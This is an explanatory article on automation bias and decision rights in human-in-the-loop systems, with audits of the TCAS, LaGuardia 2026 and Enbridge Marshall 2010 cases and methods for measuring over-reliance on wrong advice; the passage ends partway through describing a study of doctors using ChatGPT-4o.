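# Automation bias and the authority to act on AI advice in human-in-the-loop systems

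## How people respond to automated advice

In a human-in-the-loop system, a machine's output takes effect only after a person acts on it or approves it. Software that marks a possible bleed on a head scan works this way if a radiologist makes the diagnosis. So does cockpit equipment that warns of another aircraft and displays "climb", because a pilot must fly the climb. Organisations choose these systems for high-stakes work because the machine is fast and does not tire, while a person can catch its mistakes and answer for the result.

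Automated advice can fail because people follow it when it is wrong or because they do not act on it when it is right. A main cause of the first failure is what researchers call automation bias. The second has no single name because it has many causes: the person may distrust the machine, misread the message, lack the authority to act, or run out of time.

### Four outcomes

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or not, which gives four combinations. A driver using a navigation app could encounter all four in a week.

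| | The person follows the advice | The person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct use: the app shows a jam ahead, and the driver takes the detour and arrives on time. | Under-reliance: the app shows a closed bridge, but the driver assumes the map is out of date and has to turn back at the barrier. |
| The advice is wrong | Error of commission: the app's route runs down a farm track, and the driver takes it, past a "no through road" sign. | Correct override: the app's route enters a one-way street from the wrong end, and the driver sees the sign and goes round. |

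People also make errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a driver might reverse into a bollard that is plainly visible in the mirror because the parking sensor did not beep. Silence from a monitoring system amounts to advice that all is well, so errors of omission belong in the same cell of the table as errors of commission.

People must decide whether to follow advice without knowing whether it is correct. A manager who presses staff to follow the machine more readily will therefore reduce under-reliance but increase errors of commission, while urging scepticism will have the opposite effect. To reduce both at once, staff need a way to tell good advice from bad, such as an independent instrument or access to the evidence behind the advice.

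### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on what a machine reports, or doesn't report, instead of checking the evidence oneself. The term comes from research in the 1990s by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, much of it for NASA. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on part of that work, Skitka describes an error of commission as following an automated directive without verifying it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it.

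Automation bias is one possible cause of following wrong advice, which is called an error of commission. Anyone who audits decisions will want to distinguish the error from its cause. A doctor who checks the chart, finds nothing against the machine's suggestion and follows it when it is wrong has made an error of commission without automation bias.

Complacency, a related problem, means watching a system too little because it usually works. A complacent operator has not checked the gauge, whereas an operator with automation bias may have seen that the gauge contradicts the machine and followed the machine anyway. Skitka's group designed studies to separate these two causes of error. They are harder to separate for errors of omission, since poor attention alone could explain a missed event. To test that explanation, the group compared people with and without an automated aid on identical events.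 Those with the aid missed more of the events it failed to flag.

The opposite fault is under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each fault. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefit. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, starts from the finding that operators often under-use automated aids and often over-rely on them.

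Reasonable trust can look just like automation bias from the outside. Suppose an aid is right in 95 cases out of 100 and its user, working alone, is right in 85. A user who always follows the aid will make five errors in a hundred cases, all of them errors of commission, but will still do better than by working alone. In Skitka's simulator, too, people with the aid did better overall than people without it. Counting errors is therefore not enough to judge whether trust was reasonable. That depends on what evidence was within reach, how much effort checking would have taken, and how bad a mistake would have been. Ignoring a gauge that takes two seconds to read is hard to defend when an engine is at stake, but it is sensible not to repeat a day's laboratory work over a trivial matter.

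### From control rooms to AI

Concern about the people who oversee automatic systems predates the term "automation bias". *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants such as chemical works. Its central irony is that designers automate because they regard human operators as unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails.

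Bainbridge thought people were badly placed both to monitor an automated system and to take over from it. Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after years of monitoring, yet operators have to take over when the plant is behaving oddly and needs more skill than usual. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. If the computer is there because human judgement is not good enough, it is also unclear by what standard a human should accept or reject its decisions. Bainbridge called checking them an impossible task. She also knew of a plant with the opposite problem, where managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

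Mosier and Skitka shifted the question from how people take over from automation to how they use its advice. Airlines, power plants and hospitals were introducing decision aids to reduce human error, but the two psychologists suspected that people would use the aids as a mental shortcut and make new kinds of error.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley used four terms to describe how people interact with automation. "Use" is the operator's voluntary switching on or off of automation. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which leads to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglect of automation, commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. "Abuse" occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Abuse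 can promote both misuse and disuse, so an investigator who concludes only that the operator ignored the alarm may miss a cause in how the system was designed or managed.

The findings above concern automation that predates modern AI, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with newer systems. In aviation and monitoring tasks, people overlooked problems that non-AI systems failed to flag and acted on incorrect advice from them. For AI, the report cites evidence from assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and from an annotation experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected wrong suggestions less often when correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. The size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people have to account for their decisions. The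 report also gives a modern example of the fading skill Bainbridge described. In one study, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after AI support arrived.

The mechanisms described in older studies probably carry over to newer AI systems, but the rates may not, so how often people err and how much a remedy helps need measuring again on the system in question. People still have limited attention and still like shortcuts, and Bengio and colleagues name the liking for shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. The machines, however, have changed a good deal. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points to systems whose workings are opaque and probabilistic, whose performance can drift after deployment, and which may act on their own across several steps. The advice can also be harder to check. Skitka's participants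 had gauges beside the aid and knew that the gauges were always accurate, whereas someone reading a fluent summary of a patient's history may have no comparable check short of reading the whole record.

### Who may act, and who can

Even a person who judges the advice perfectly may be unable to use it. A decision right is a rule that sets out who may take a given action, within what limits and with whose consent. Formal authority is the right to decide as written in law, rules or a job description. Usable authority is formal authority together with the information, means and time to exercise it in the case at hand. (Economists draw a similar line between formal and real authority.)

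A hospital can assign a decision on paper and still have nobody able to act on a correct warning. For example, monitoring software on a hospital ward at night might flag a patient who is getting worse. The nurse sees the alert, believes it and has time to act, but is not allowed to prescribe the drug. The doctor who can prescribe it is in the operating theatre and will not see a message for an hour. The nurse lacks formal authority, and the doctor lacks usable authority for that hour.

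Gaube and colleagues write that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise that action is necessary and enough control to carry it out. They warn that poor designs create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. Bainbridge had earlier described a version of this problem, in which an operator calls the plant supervisor in an emergency. The supervisor has the rank to take over, but cannot do so well without recent practice, and anyone who must act quickly has to rely on minimal information.

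### From correct advice to action

Designers and regulators had to settle authority and timing in advance for the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), an older form of automation. It works on board the aircraft, independently of air traffic control, as a last resort when other measures to keep aircraft apart have failed. Every second it interrogates the transponders of surrounding aircraft, radio units that can reply with the aircraft's altitude. From the replies it estimates the time left until the closest approach, essentially the distance between the aircraft divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. The *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, gives the sequence. A traffic advisory typically comes 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach, so that the pilots can look for the other aircraft and get ready. A resolution advisory,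 an instruction such as "climb" or "descend", typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach. When both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate over a data link so that if one crew gets "climb", the other gets "descend". Pilots should normally disconnect the autopilot and begin a required change of vertical speed within five seconds. Under *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, as published by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, they must follow the advisory even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would jeopardise the aircraft. Once the pilot reports the advisory, the controller must not try to alter the flight path. At least 25,000 aircraft carry the current generation, TCAS II, and since March 2025 European operators may also use a newer system, ACAS Xa.

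Even with all this in place, pilots sometimes ignore resolution advisories or manoeuvre the opposite way, as ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, has noted. Correct advice becomes action only if the person notices it, understands it, believes it, has permission to act on it and carries it out in time. All five conditions must hold, so the chance of action is a product:

P(action) = P(noticed) × P(understood) × P(believed) × P(permitted) × P(in time),

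where each factor is the chance that a condition holds given that the earlier ones do. If each holds in 90% of cases, the product is 0.9⁵, or about 59%: four correct warnings in ten come to nothing, though no single step looks bad. If four conditions hold 99% of the time and one holds half the time, the result is 48%, and perfecting the four good steps would lift it only to 50%.

What people notice depends partly on how much else is competing for their attention. Bainbridge wanted audible alarms for rare events, because nobody can keep watch for them, but she added that too many flashing red lights will confuse operators.

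A pilot can hear an advisory and still misunderstand it. An earlier version of TCAS used the words "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to instruct pilots to reduce their rate of climb or descent, but some pilots increased it. EUROCONTROL reports that a study of French airspace found 15 such responses in 2004 and 2005. The next version replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off".

When people don't believe advice, it is usually because they have other evidence that seems better. In a safety bulletin, EUROCONTROL (2002) described the pilot of a BAe 146, a short-haul jet, who received a "climb" advisory from TCAS while he could see a Boeing 747 nearby. The controller had given wrong traffic information, and the 747's descent was hard to see because its nose was still up. The BAe 146 pilot chose to descend. The 747's pilot also descended, correctly following a "descend" advisory, and the aircraft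 passed 100 feet apart vertically and half a nautical mile apart horizontally. TCAS had better data than the controllers because it updated every second, while their radar took four to ten seconds and could show a manoeuvring aircraft's altitude with an error of as much as 500 feet. Belief is also the condition that most needs to depend on whether the advice is right. A louder alarm or a clearer phrase makes people more likely to follow advice whether it is right or wrong.

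In another encounter from the same bulletin, a 747 pilot received a "climb" advisory but kept descending because he could see the other aircraft, a DC-10, and his airline's procedures at the time gave visual avoidance priority over the advisory. A last-second manoeuvre injured passengers and flight attendants, and the 747 passed a reported 10 metres beneath the DC-10.

The last condition is time, where the machine can have a large advantage. A controller who spots a conflict has to assess it, devise a solution and radio it to the pilot, perhaps on a busy frequency. TCAS detects the risk and presents a manoeuvre in under a second, which leaves the pilot most of the available time to act. Some failures develop within a few seconds, too fast for a person to respond. For these, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences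 of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

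## Finding where correct advice was lost

An investigator can use the five conditions as a checklist. When correct advice has come to nothing, the task is to find the first condition that failed, and for that the auditor needs a record of the case, built up in this order:

1. Establish what the system displayed or sounded, and when, to the second if events moved that fast. Logs and recordings are better than memory. If the system produced nothing, nobody lost any advice. The failure lies in detection, and the repair is a better sensor or model.
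2. List everyone who received the output. An alarm on a screen in an empty room reached nobody.
3. Reconstruct what each recipient could see and hear at that moment, including any evidence that pointed the other way.
4. Find out what each recipient could do without asking, and whose consent anything further would have needed.
5. Take the conditions in turn (noticed, understood, believed, permitted, in time) and mark the first that failed.

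The first three conditions are easy to confuse because they all concern what went on in someone's head. Interviews can usually separate them. A person who has no memory of the alarm probably didn't notice it. Someone who remembers it but can't say what action it called for, or who was supposed to act, didn't understand it. Someone who gives a reason for discounting it understood it well enough but didn't believe it. If the evidence doesn't show which condition failed, the right entry is "unknown", since a guess may lead to spending money on the wrong repair.

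Marking the first failure matters because fixing a later condition would not have saved that case. The later conditions are still worth checking, because a louder alarm does little if the nurse who hears it isn't allowed to act. If there were several warnings or recipients, each pairing of warning and recipient needs its own line in the audit, because the warnings may have failed for different reasons.

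### LaGuardia, 22 March 2026

Late that evening an Air Canada Express jet landing at LaGuardia Airport in New York hit a fire truck that was crossing the runway. Both pilots died. The truck, call sign Truck 1, was leading a convoy of seven vehicles to another airliner, whose crew had declared an emergency. One of the two controllers in the tower was busy coordinating the emergency, so the other, who was responsible for the runways, was giving instructions on both controllers' radio frequencies.

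The times below come from the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB does not give an exact clock time for the collision in the report, but puts it roughly two seconds after 23:37:22.

| Time | Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23:35:07 | 137 | The controller clears the jet to land. |
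| 23:36:44 | 40 | The controller asks which vehicle needs to cross the runway. |
| 23:36:51 | 33 | Red lights come on at the crossing. Truck 1 is standing about 460 feet from the runway's edge. |
| 23:37:04 | 20 | The controller clears Truck 1 and its convoy to cross. The jet is about 130 feet up and 4,400 feet from the crossing. |
| 23:37:07 | 17 | Truck 1's crew reads back the clearance and starts to move. |
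| 23:37:12 | 12 | The controller gives another aircraft a taxi instruction, then immediately tells Truck 1 to stop. |
| 23:37:17 | 7 | The jet's main wheels touch down. Truck 1 has passed the line where vehicles wait, at about 24 mph. |
| 23:37:20 | 4 | The controller again tells Truck 1 to stop. It is just over 100 feet from the runway, at about 29 mph. |
| 23:37:21 | 3 | The red lights go out. |
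| 23:37:22 | 2 | Truck 1 enters the runway at 30 mph. |
| 23:37:24 | 0 | The jet hits the truck. |

The audit should cover the warnings from the alarm in the tower, the red lights and the calls to stop. The first two came from older automation, not AI.

The tower's surveillance system, ASDE-X, shows controllers the aircraft and vehicles on the ground and can sound an alert when two of them are on course to conflict. It gave no alert. None of the vehicles carried a transponder, so the system had to rely on radar echoes, which kept merging and separating because the vehicles were close together. The display showed two targets where there were seven vehicles. Without a dependable track for Truck 1, the software could not compare its path with the jet's. The audit of this warning therefore ends at its first step, because the system failed to detect the conflict. According to The Philadelphia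 Inquirer's *Fire truck in deadly LaGuardia crash lacked equipment* (2026), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had urged airports with this kind of system in May 2025 to fit transponders to their vehicles.

The red lights in the taxiway worked. ASDE-X switches them on automatically when an aircraft is approaching to land. This requires the aircraft's position but not the truck's, so the system could light the crossing without raising an alert in the tower. The lights were on for 30 seconds, including the 13 seconds before the controller gave the clearance. FLYING magazine's *NTSB: Airport Truck Missed Warnings* listed among its main points that the lights were off. They did go out about three seconds before the impact, because the system is designed to switch them off two or three seconds before the aircraft reaches each crossing. The difference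 matters to the audit because lights that were off throughout would have meant an equipment fault for the airport to fix. Since they were on, the failure came somewhere between the lights and the driver's response.

Two of the five conditions, permission and time, appear to have held for the lights. The FAA's *Runway Status Lights Vehicle Operator Reference Guide* tells drivers who have a clearance but see red lights not to cross, and to radio the tower that they have stopped, so a driver needs nobody's consent to obey the lights. The truck was stationary when the lights came on and stayed there for another 16 seconds. If so, the failure was in noticing, understanding or believing the lights, and the published facts don't show which. The preliminary report contains the recollections of Truck 1's turret operator, but nothing from its driver and nothing on whether either of them saw the lights.

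Disbelief seems the most likely reason the red lights did not stop the crew, though the evidence for this is only general. The crew had just received a spoken clearance from a person whose job is to know what is on the runway. In a safety alert to airlines, the FAA described several instances in which flight crews with a clearance had ignored the red lights. The FAA also noted that controllers get no indication of when the lights are on, so the controller at LaGuardia would have learned that the lights contradicted the clearance only if the driver had stopped and called.

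The calls to stop came from people, but the audit works the same way. The turret operator remembered hearing "stop stop stop" on the tower frequency and not knowing whom it was for. He then heard "Truck 1 stop stop stop", realised it meant his own truck, and noticed that they had entered the runway. The failure was in understanding, because he had noticed the first call but it didn't say whom it was for. The controller had spoken to another aircraft a moment earlier, which probably added to the confusion.

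The truck driver understood the controller's call too late to avoid the collision. At its briefing two days after the accident, the NTSB put the first call nine seconds before the impact. Interpolating between the positions in the timeline puts the truck about 300 feet from the runway at that moment, moving at about 20 mph. A driver who took a second and a half to react and braked at a third of gravity would have stopped within 100 feet. At the second call, the same driver would have needed about 150 feet and had little more than 100. The reaction time and braking rate are rough assumptions, not the NTSB's figures, but the estimate suggests that the truck could have stopped short of the runway after the first call but not after the second.

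It isn't certain whose voice the turret operator heard first. The driver of another truck in the convoy, Truck 7, also saw the jet and radioed "stop stop stop", and no recording exists of the firefighters' own channel. Newsday (2026) attributed the call that caused the confusion to a firefighter, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), reporting on the same document, attributed it to the controller. The answer affects what needs to be fixed, because controllers and fire crews have separate training and radio rules.

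The final report could settle this and change other parts of the audit. Investigators have kept the truck's data recorder and the tablet that showed its crew nearby traffic, which may show when the driver braked and what was on the screen. Investigators may also learn whether the crew saw the lights, what their training said about a clearance that conflicts with a red light, and whether an alert in the tower would have come early enough to help.

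Staffing is also unresolved. According to the preliminary report, two controllers were normal for that shift. But Funk (2026), citing an unnamed official, reported for the Associated Press in *2 LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work an hour early* that two more should still have been at work when the crash happened and could have provided backup. If the NTSB confirms this, the audit would also need to consider, at an earlier step, whether a colleague would have caught the problem with the clearance. The investigation will probably run into 2027.

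### Marshall, Michigan, July 2010

The people in charge at Marshall had all night, whereas everything at LaGuardia happened within about half a minute. Line 6B, a pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge, broke open in a wetland at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010. Enbridge's control centre in Edmonton, Alberta, learned of it at 11:17 the next morning, when a worker from a local gas utility phoned to report oil in a creek. By then the control centre had restarted the pipeline twice. NTSB investigators estimated that 843,444 gallons spilled in total, and that staff had pumped about 683,436 gallons of that, or 81%, into the broken pipe during the two restarts.

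Correct alarms reached the control centre from the first minutes. Enbridge's leak detection software, the Material Balance System, was again conventional automation. It used a hydraulic model to estimate how much oil should be flowing through each section, compared the estimate with the flow meter readings and raised an alarm when the difference was too large. A "5-minute" alarm, which indicated the largest class of leak, appeared within about five minutes of the rupture.

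Four kinds of staff helped decide how to respond to such an alarm. The operator ran the pipeline and had authority under company procedures to shut it down whenever he judged that safety required it. He reported leak alarms to a shift lead, who managed the operators and was not required to keep up technical skills. An analyst outside the chain of command examined the alarms from the leak detection software. If they couldn't settle a problem, it went to an on-call supervisor.

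On the evening of the rupture, the analyst told the operator that the alarm was caused by column separation, a bubble of vapour that breaks up the column of oil in a pipe. This is common when a line starts or stops, and the operator was carrying out a planned shutdown. The alarm soon cleared by itself, as such alarms do when the oil stops moving, and everyone stopped worrying. At the change of shift, nobody told the incoming operator about the alarm.

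He started the line at 4:04 a.m. and got another leak alarm eight minutes later. A second analyst also blamed column separation. The operator kept pumping for an hour while the pressure downstream of Marshall stayed close to zero. Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons since he started the line. The operator told a colleague at the terminal that either the line had drained or he had a leak.

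The staff then telephoned the on-call supervisor. The analyst called the alarm "false", on the ground that the software was unreliable when there was vapour in the pipe, and the supervisor told them to try again. The second restart lasted about half an hour and went no better. "Something about this feels wrong," the operator said just before he went home. The morning shift was more suspicious, and one of its leads asked the regional manager in Chicago whether to send somebody to walk the line. The manager thought not. Nobody had telephoned to complain of a smell, and he was content for them to start the line a third time. (Residents had in fact been reporting the smell since 9:25 the previous evening, but to the 911 emergency service and not to Enbridge.)

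The operators noticed and reported the alarms, and they consulted an analyst because they understood that the alarms signalled a possible leak. They had the authority to keep the line shut and hours in which to use it. The first condition to fail was belief in the alarms, which failed at about 6:05 p.m. and again at each later decision, with different people on duty. When the same condition fails repeatedly across shifts, an auditor should look for the cause in how the organisation works before looking at any one person.

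Staff dismissed the alarms as column separation, an explanation with a flaw that anyone could have found at the time. A large loss of oil also leaves a void in the pipe, which the software would show as column separation. The analysts may well have been right that the column had separated, but that was no reason to rule out a leak. The land around Marshall is also fairly flat, whereas column separation usually happens where a pipeline climbs, and nobody had ever attributed an alarm near Marshall to it. Company procedures told operators to treat a gap of more than 10% between the oil going in and the oil coming out as a confirmed leak.

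The operators also had less authority in practice than on paper. They had no training in the leak detection software, so their right to stop the line depended on someone else's reading of it. Under the control centre's procedures, staff could restart without approval after a "false" alarm, but after a "valid" one they needed consent from the on-call supervisor or regional management. The analyst's choice of word therefore determined how much scrutiny a restart would get. Yet that word did not appear in the analysts' flowchart, under which they were to report that the software was unreliable and leave the decision to the operator. The NTSB concluded that the analyst had in fact become the team's leader, although nobody had assigned him that role.

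Enbridge had a rule for this situation. When a pipeline broke in Minnesota in 1991, the company's controllers in Edmonton blamed the alarms on column separation and faulty instruments, and kept pumping for more than an hour. Enbridge then required staff to shut down any line whose abnormal readings they couldn't explain within 10 minutes. By 2010 they had become used to exceeding that limit. On the first restart, a shift lead used a draft procedure that allowed extra time to refill a line known to have drained. A rule for unexplained readings also has a gap, because any plausible explanation can seem to satisfy it. The NTSB criticised the procedures for not making staff rule out a leak first.

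More or better sensors would have changed little at Marshall. The restarts caused four-fifths of the spill, all but about 160,000 gallons. That oil would have stayed out of the wetland if someone with the authority to keep the line shut had believed the alarms by four in the morning.

### Auditing many cases

An audit of one case shows only where that warning stopped, so an organisation choosing what to repair has to audit many cases to find where most of its warnings stop. It should include every correct warning from a given period, whether or not harm followed, because a sample made up only of disasters would overstate every rate of failure.

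In a hypothetical hospital ward, software monitors patients for signs that they are getting worse. Over 2,000 patient-days (for example, 20 beds for 100 days), 40 patients deteriorate and the software flags 32 of them, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches, is 80%. Suppose audits of those 32 cases give the probabilities below, each conditional on the stages before it.

| Stage | Chance | Patients left | Lost at this stage |
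|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deteriorates | | 40 | |
| Software flags the patient | 0.80 | 32 | 8 |
| Nurse notices the alarm | 0.95 | 30.4 | 1.6 |
| Nurse understands it | 0.90 | 27.4 | 3.0 |
| Nurse believes it | 0.80 | 21.9 | 5.5 |
| Nurse has permission to act | 0.70 | 15.3 | 6.6 |
| Treatment comes in time | 0.80 | 12.3 | 3.1 |

All five conditions hold in 38% of cases (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.383), so the alarm leads to help for about 12 of the 32 flagged patients.

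The hospital could buy a better model or let nurses start the treatment themselves. Raising the model's sensitivity from 80% to 90% would mean 36 flagged patients instead of 32, and the ward would help about 13.8 of them (36 × 0.383), one or two more than before. Letting nurses start the treatment would raise the chance of permission from 0.70 to 1, and the ward would help about 17.5 patients, five more than before. Even a perfect model that flagged all 40 patients would raise the number helped only to 15.3 if nothing else changed.

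Because the probabilities multiply, making one condition certain divides the number of patients helped by that condition's previous probability. Removing the permission barrier therefore multiplies the number helped by 1/0.70, or 1.43. Making noticing certain multiplies it by only 1.05, because noticing already happens 95% of the time. Fixing a stage can also help fewer patients than were lost there. The permission barrier blocks treatment for 6.6 patients, but removing it helps only 5.3 of them, because treatment would still come too late for the rest.

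The calculation makes two simplifications that matter for anyone copying the method. It leaves out false alarms, which also take up nurses' time. It also counts every patient helped after an alarm as a benefit of the software, although nurses would have spotted some of them on their own, so the software's real benefit is smaller than 12.

The chances are also hard to measure. Only about 22 of the 32 flagged patients reach the permission stage. If the nurse had permission in 15 of those 22 cases, the estimate is 68%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 84%. Removing the barrier might therefore increase the number of patients helped by only a fifth, or it might more than double it. An auditor can narrow this range by collecting cases for longer and by also checking the rules and the roster for patients lost at earlier stages. Whether the nurse believed the alarm is harder to measure,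 because the evidence has to come from interviews. A nurse who was too busy to respond may sincerely say afterwards that the alarm had seemed doubtful.

Changing one condition can also change the others. If the hospital gets the extra sensitivity by setting the software to flag patients more readily, nurses will see more false alarms and may believe only 70% of the correct alarms instead of 80%. The ward would then help 12.1 patients, slightly fewer than before the change. Side effects can also be favourable. If nurses no longer have to wait for a doctor, treatment may come in time in 90% of cases instead of 80%, and the ward would help 19.7 patients instead of 17.5. The calculation is therefore useful for deciding which repair to try first, but the ward has to count again after making it.

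### The objection from hindsight

An auditor already knows the outcome, and people who know an outcome tend to overrate how easily others could have foreseen it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. An alarm at 6:03 p.m. looks unmistakable to an investigator who has seen photographs of an oil-soaked wetland, but to the operator it was one more alarm during a shutdown. In 2010 Enbridge's analysts averaged between 1.6 and 4.2 calls per shift about such alarms, and one analyst estimated that three in five were due to column separation. The NTSB called it "natural" for the staff to assume that this was another case of column separation. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that after LaGuardia, the NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, warned against blaming the controllers, who were working under a heavy load.

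The objection about hindsight is sound, but it does not affect all five conditions equally. An auditor can check the hospital's rules to see whether the nurse had the right to prescribe, and can use speed and distance to work out whether the truck still had room to stop. Neither answer depends on how the case turned out. Hindsight most distorts judgements about belief, where the auditor has to decide whether doubt was reasonable.

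For those, the third step of the procedure gives some protection, because it limits the auditor to what the person could see at the time. What people said before they knew the outcome gives better protection. At Marshall, the night operator mentioned a possible leak during the first restart, and the terminal operator raised the same worry with both shift leads and the analyst before anyone had found oil. An auditor who concludes that the staff could have suspected a rupture is relying on what two of them said that morning. A hospital could also give reviewers the record only up to the moment of decision, mixed in with cases where the alarm was false, and ask what they would have done. If the reviewers also dismiss most of the correct alarms, the nurses' judgement is not the main problem, and the ward needs to change the information the alarm gives them.

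Including false alarms in the audit also prevents a bias that careful reviewing can't remove. An audit of only correct warnings can only show that staff should have trusted the machine more. It leaves out the 20 false alarms that a nurse correctly dismissed last month. Before anyone tells the nurses to trust the machine more, the ward therefore has to examine the false alarms too and count how often staff followed them.

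## Measuring and reducing automation bias

A ward that counts how often its nurses followed false alarms has half of a measurement. It also needs to know how often they followed true ones, because nurses who ignored every alarm would do perfectly on the first count. Both counts need cases with a known answer, which someone has established without relying on the machine or on the person under test. Old scans with a later biopsy result would do, and so would simulator runs with a known fault. The auditor sorts the cases into the four outcomes (correct use, under-reliance, error of commission, correct override) and works out two rates:

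Rate of following wrong advice = errors of commission ÷ all cases with wrong advice

Rate of following right advice = correct uses ÷ all cases with right advice

The gap between how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice measures how well they tell the two apart. The gap is zero for someone who accepts all advice (100% on both rates) or rejects all of it (0% on both). It is large for someone who follows most of the correct advice and little of the incorrect advice.

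### Why an agreement rate misleads

Software can easily log how often people agree with it or override it, because this doesn't require knowing the right answers, but neither rate measures automation bias. The table shows three hypothetical readers who each judge 200 scans as normal or abnormal, using an aid that is right on 180 and wrong on 20.

| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
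| Right advice followed (of 180) | 180 | 162 | 178 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Override rate | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Rate of following right advice | 100% | 90% | 99% |
| Rate of following wrong advice | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Correct final answers | 180 (90%) | 164 (82%) | 196 (98%) |

Readers B and C look the same in the log because each overrides the aid 20 times. C does so almost only when the aid is wrong, while B overrides it on one scan in ten, whether it is right or not. B makes 36 errors, compared with 20 for A, who never overrides the aid. A manager who took overrides as a sign of careful checking would therefore rate B above A.

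The agreement rate hides the difference because it is a weighted average:

agreement rate = p × (rate of following right advice) + (1 − p) × (rate of following wrong advice),

where p is the share of advice that is right. With p at 0.9, a reader whose rate of following wrong advice falls from 90% to 10% lowers the agreement rate by only eight points. With p at 0.99, the same improvement lowers it by less than one point. So the better the machine is, the less an agreement rate reveals about what people do when it fails. The rate can also move when people's judgement hasn't changed at all. If an update makes the software less accurate and staff catch the new mistakes, agreement drops.

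### Planting errors

A good aid makes too few mistakes for an auditor to measure automation bias by waiting for them. An aid that is right 98% of the time gives 20 wrong answers in 1,000 cases, and in everyday work nobody may learn which 20. Researchers therefore plant wrong advice among the right advice, and an organisation can do the same with past cases or in a simulator. If it plants an error in a live case, a second person needs to know about the error and remove it before anyone acts on the result.

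The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the system makes, and at least some should fall on cases that staff can solve alone, because a person who follows wrong advice on a hard case may have had no way to know better. For this reason, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the American public, measures automation bias only on the easy version of its identification task. If half the advice in a test is wrong, people may grow wary, and the test could understate how readily they would follow a rare error at work.

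To measure errors of omission, the auditor plants real problems that the machine does not flag and compares how often people using the machine miss them with how often people working without it do, as Skitka's group did.

Small samples are as much of a problem here as in the audit of correct warnings. If staff follow 6 of 20 pieces of wrong advice, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 15% to 52%. Ten answers from one nurse also provide less information than one answer from each of ten nurses.

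A person who agrees with wrong advice may have been swayed by it, or may have made the same mistake without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes a stricter measure from an earlier review that counts "negative consultations", in which wrong advice overturns a person's correct first judgement. Suppose staff receive wrong advice on 100 yes-or-no cases. They get 80 right at first, then change 24 of those answers to match the advice. On the other 20, their first answer already matches the wrong advice, and they keep it. Their final answers match the wrong advice in 44% of all cases, but the advice overturned only 24 of their 80 correct first answers, or 30%.

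The drawback of this count is that asking people for the first judgement may make them more careful. To learn what happens in ordinary work, an auditor can instead give the same cases to a second group that gets no advice, and compare the two groups' errors.

### What people do with wrong advice

The early figures come from a flight simulator experiment with a conventional monitoring aid, not AI. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

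Wrong AI advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had set them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures compare wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice, so part of each drop comes from losing the help that correct advice gives.

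The advice in those studies was short, whereas a chatbot gives a written argument that users can choose whether to consult. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a test of that arrangement with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the doctors and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other half.

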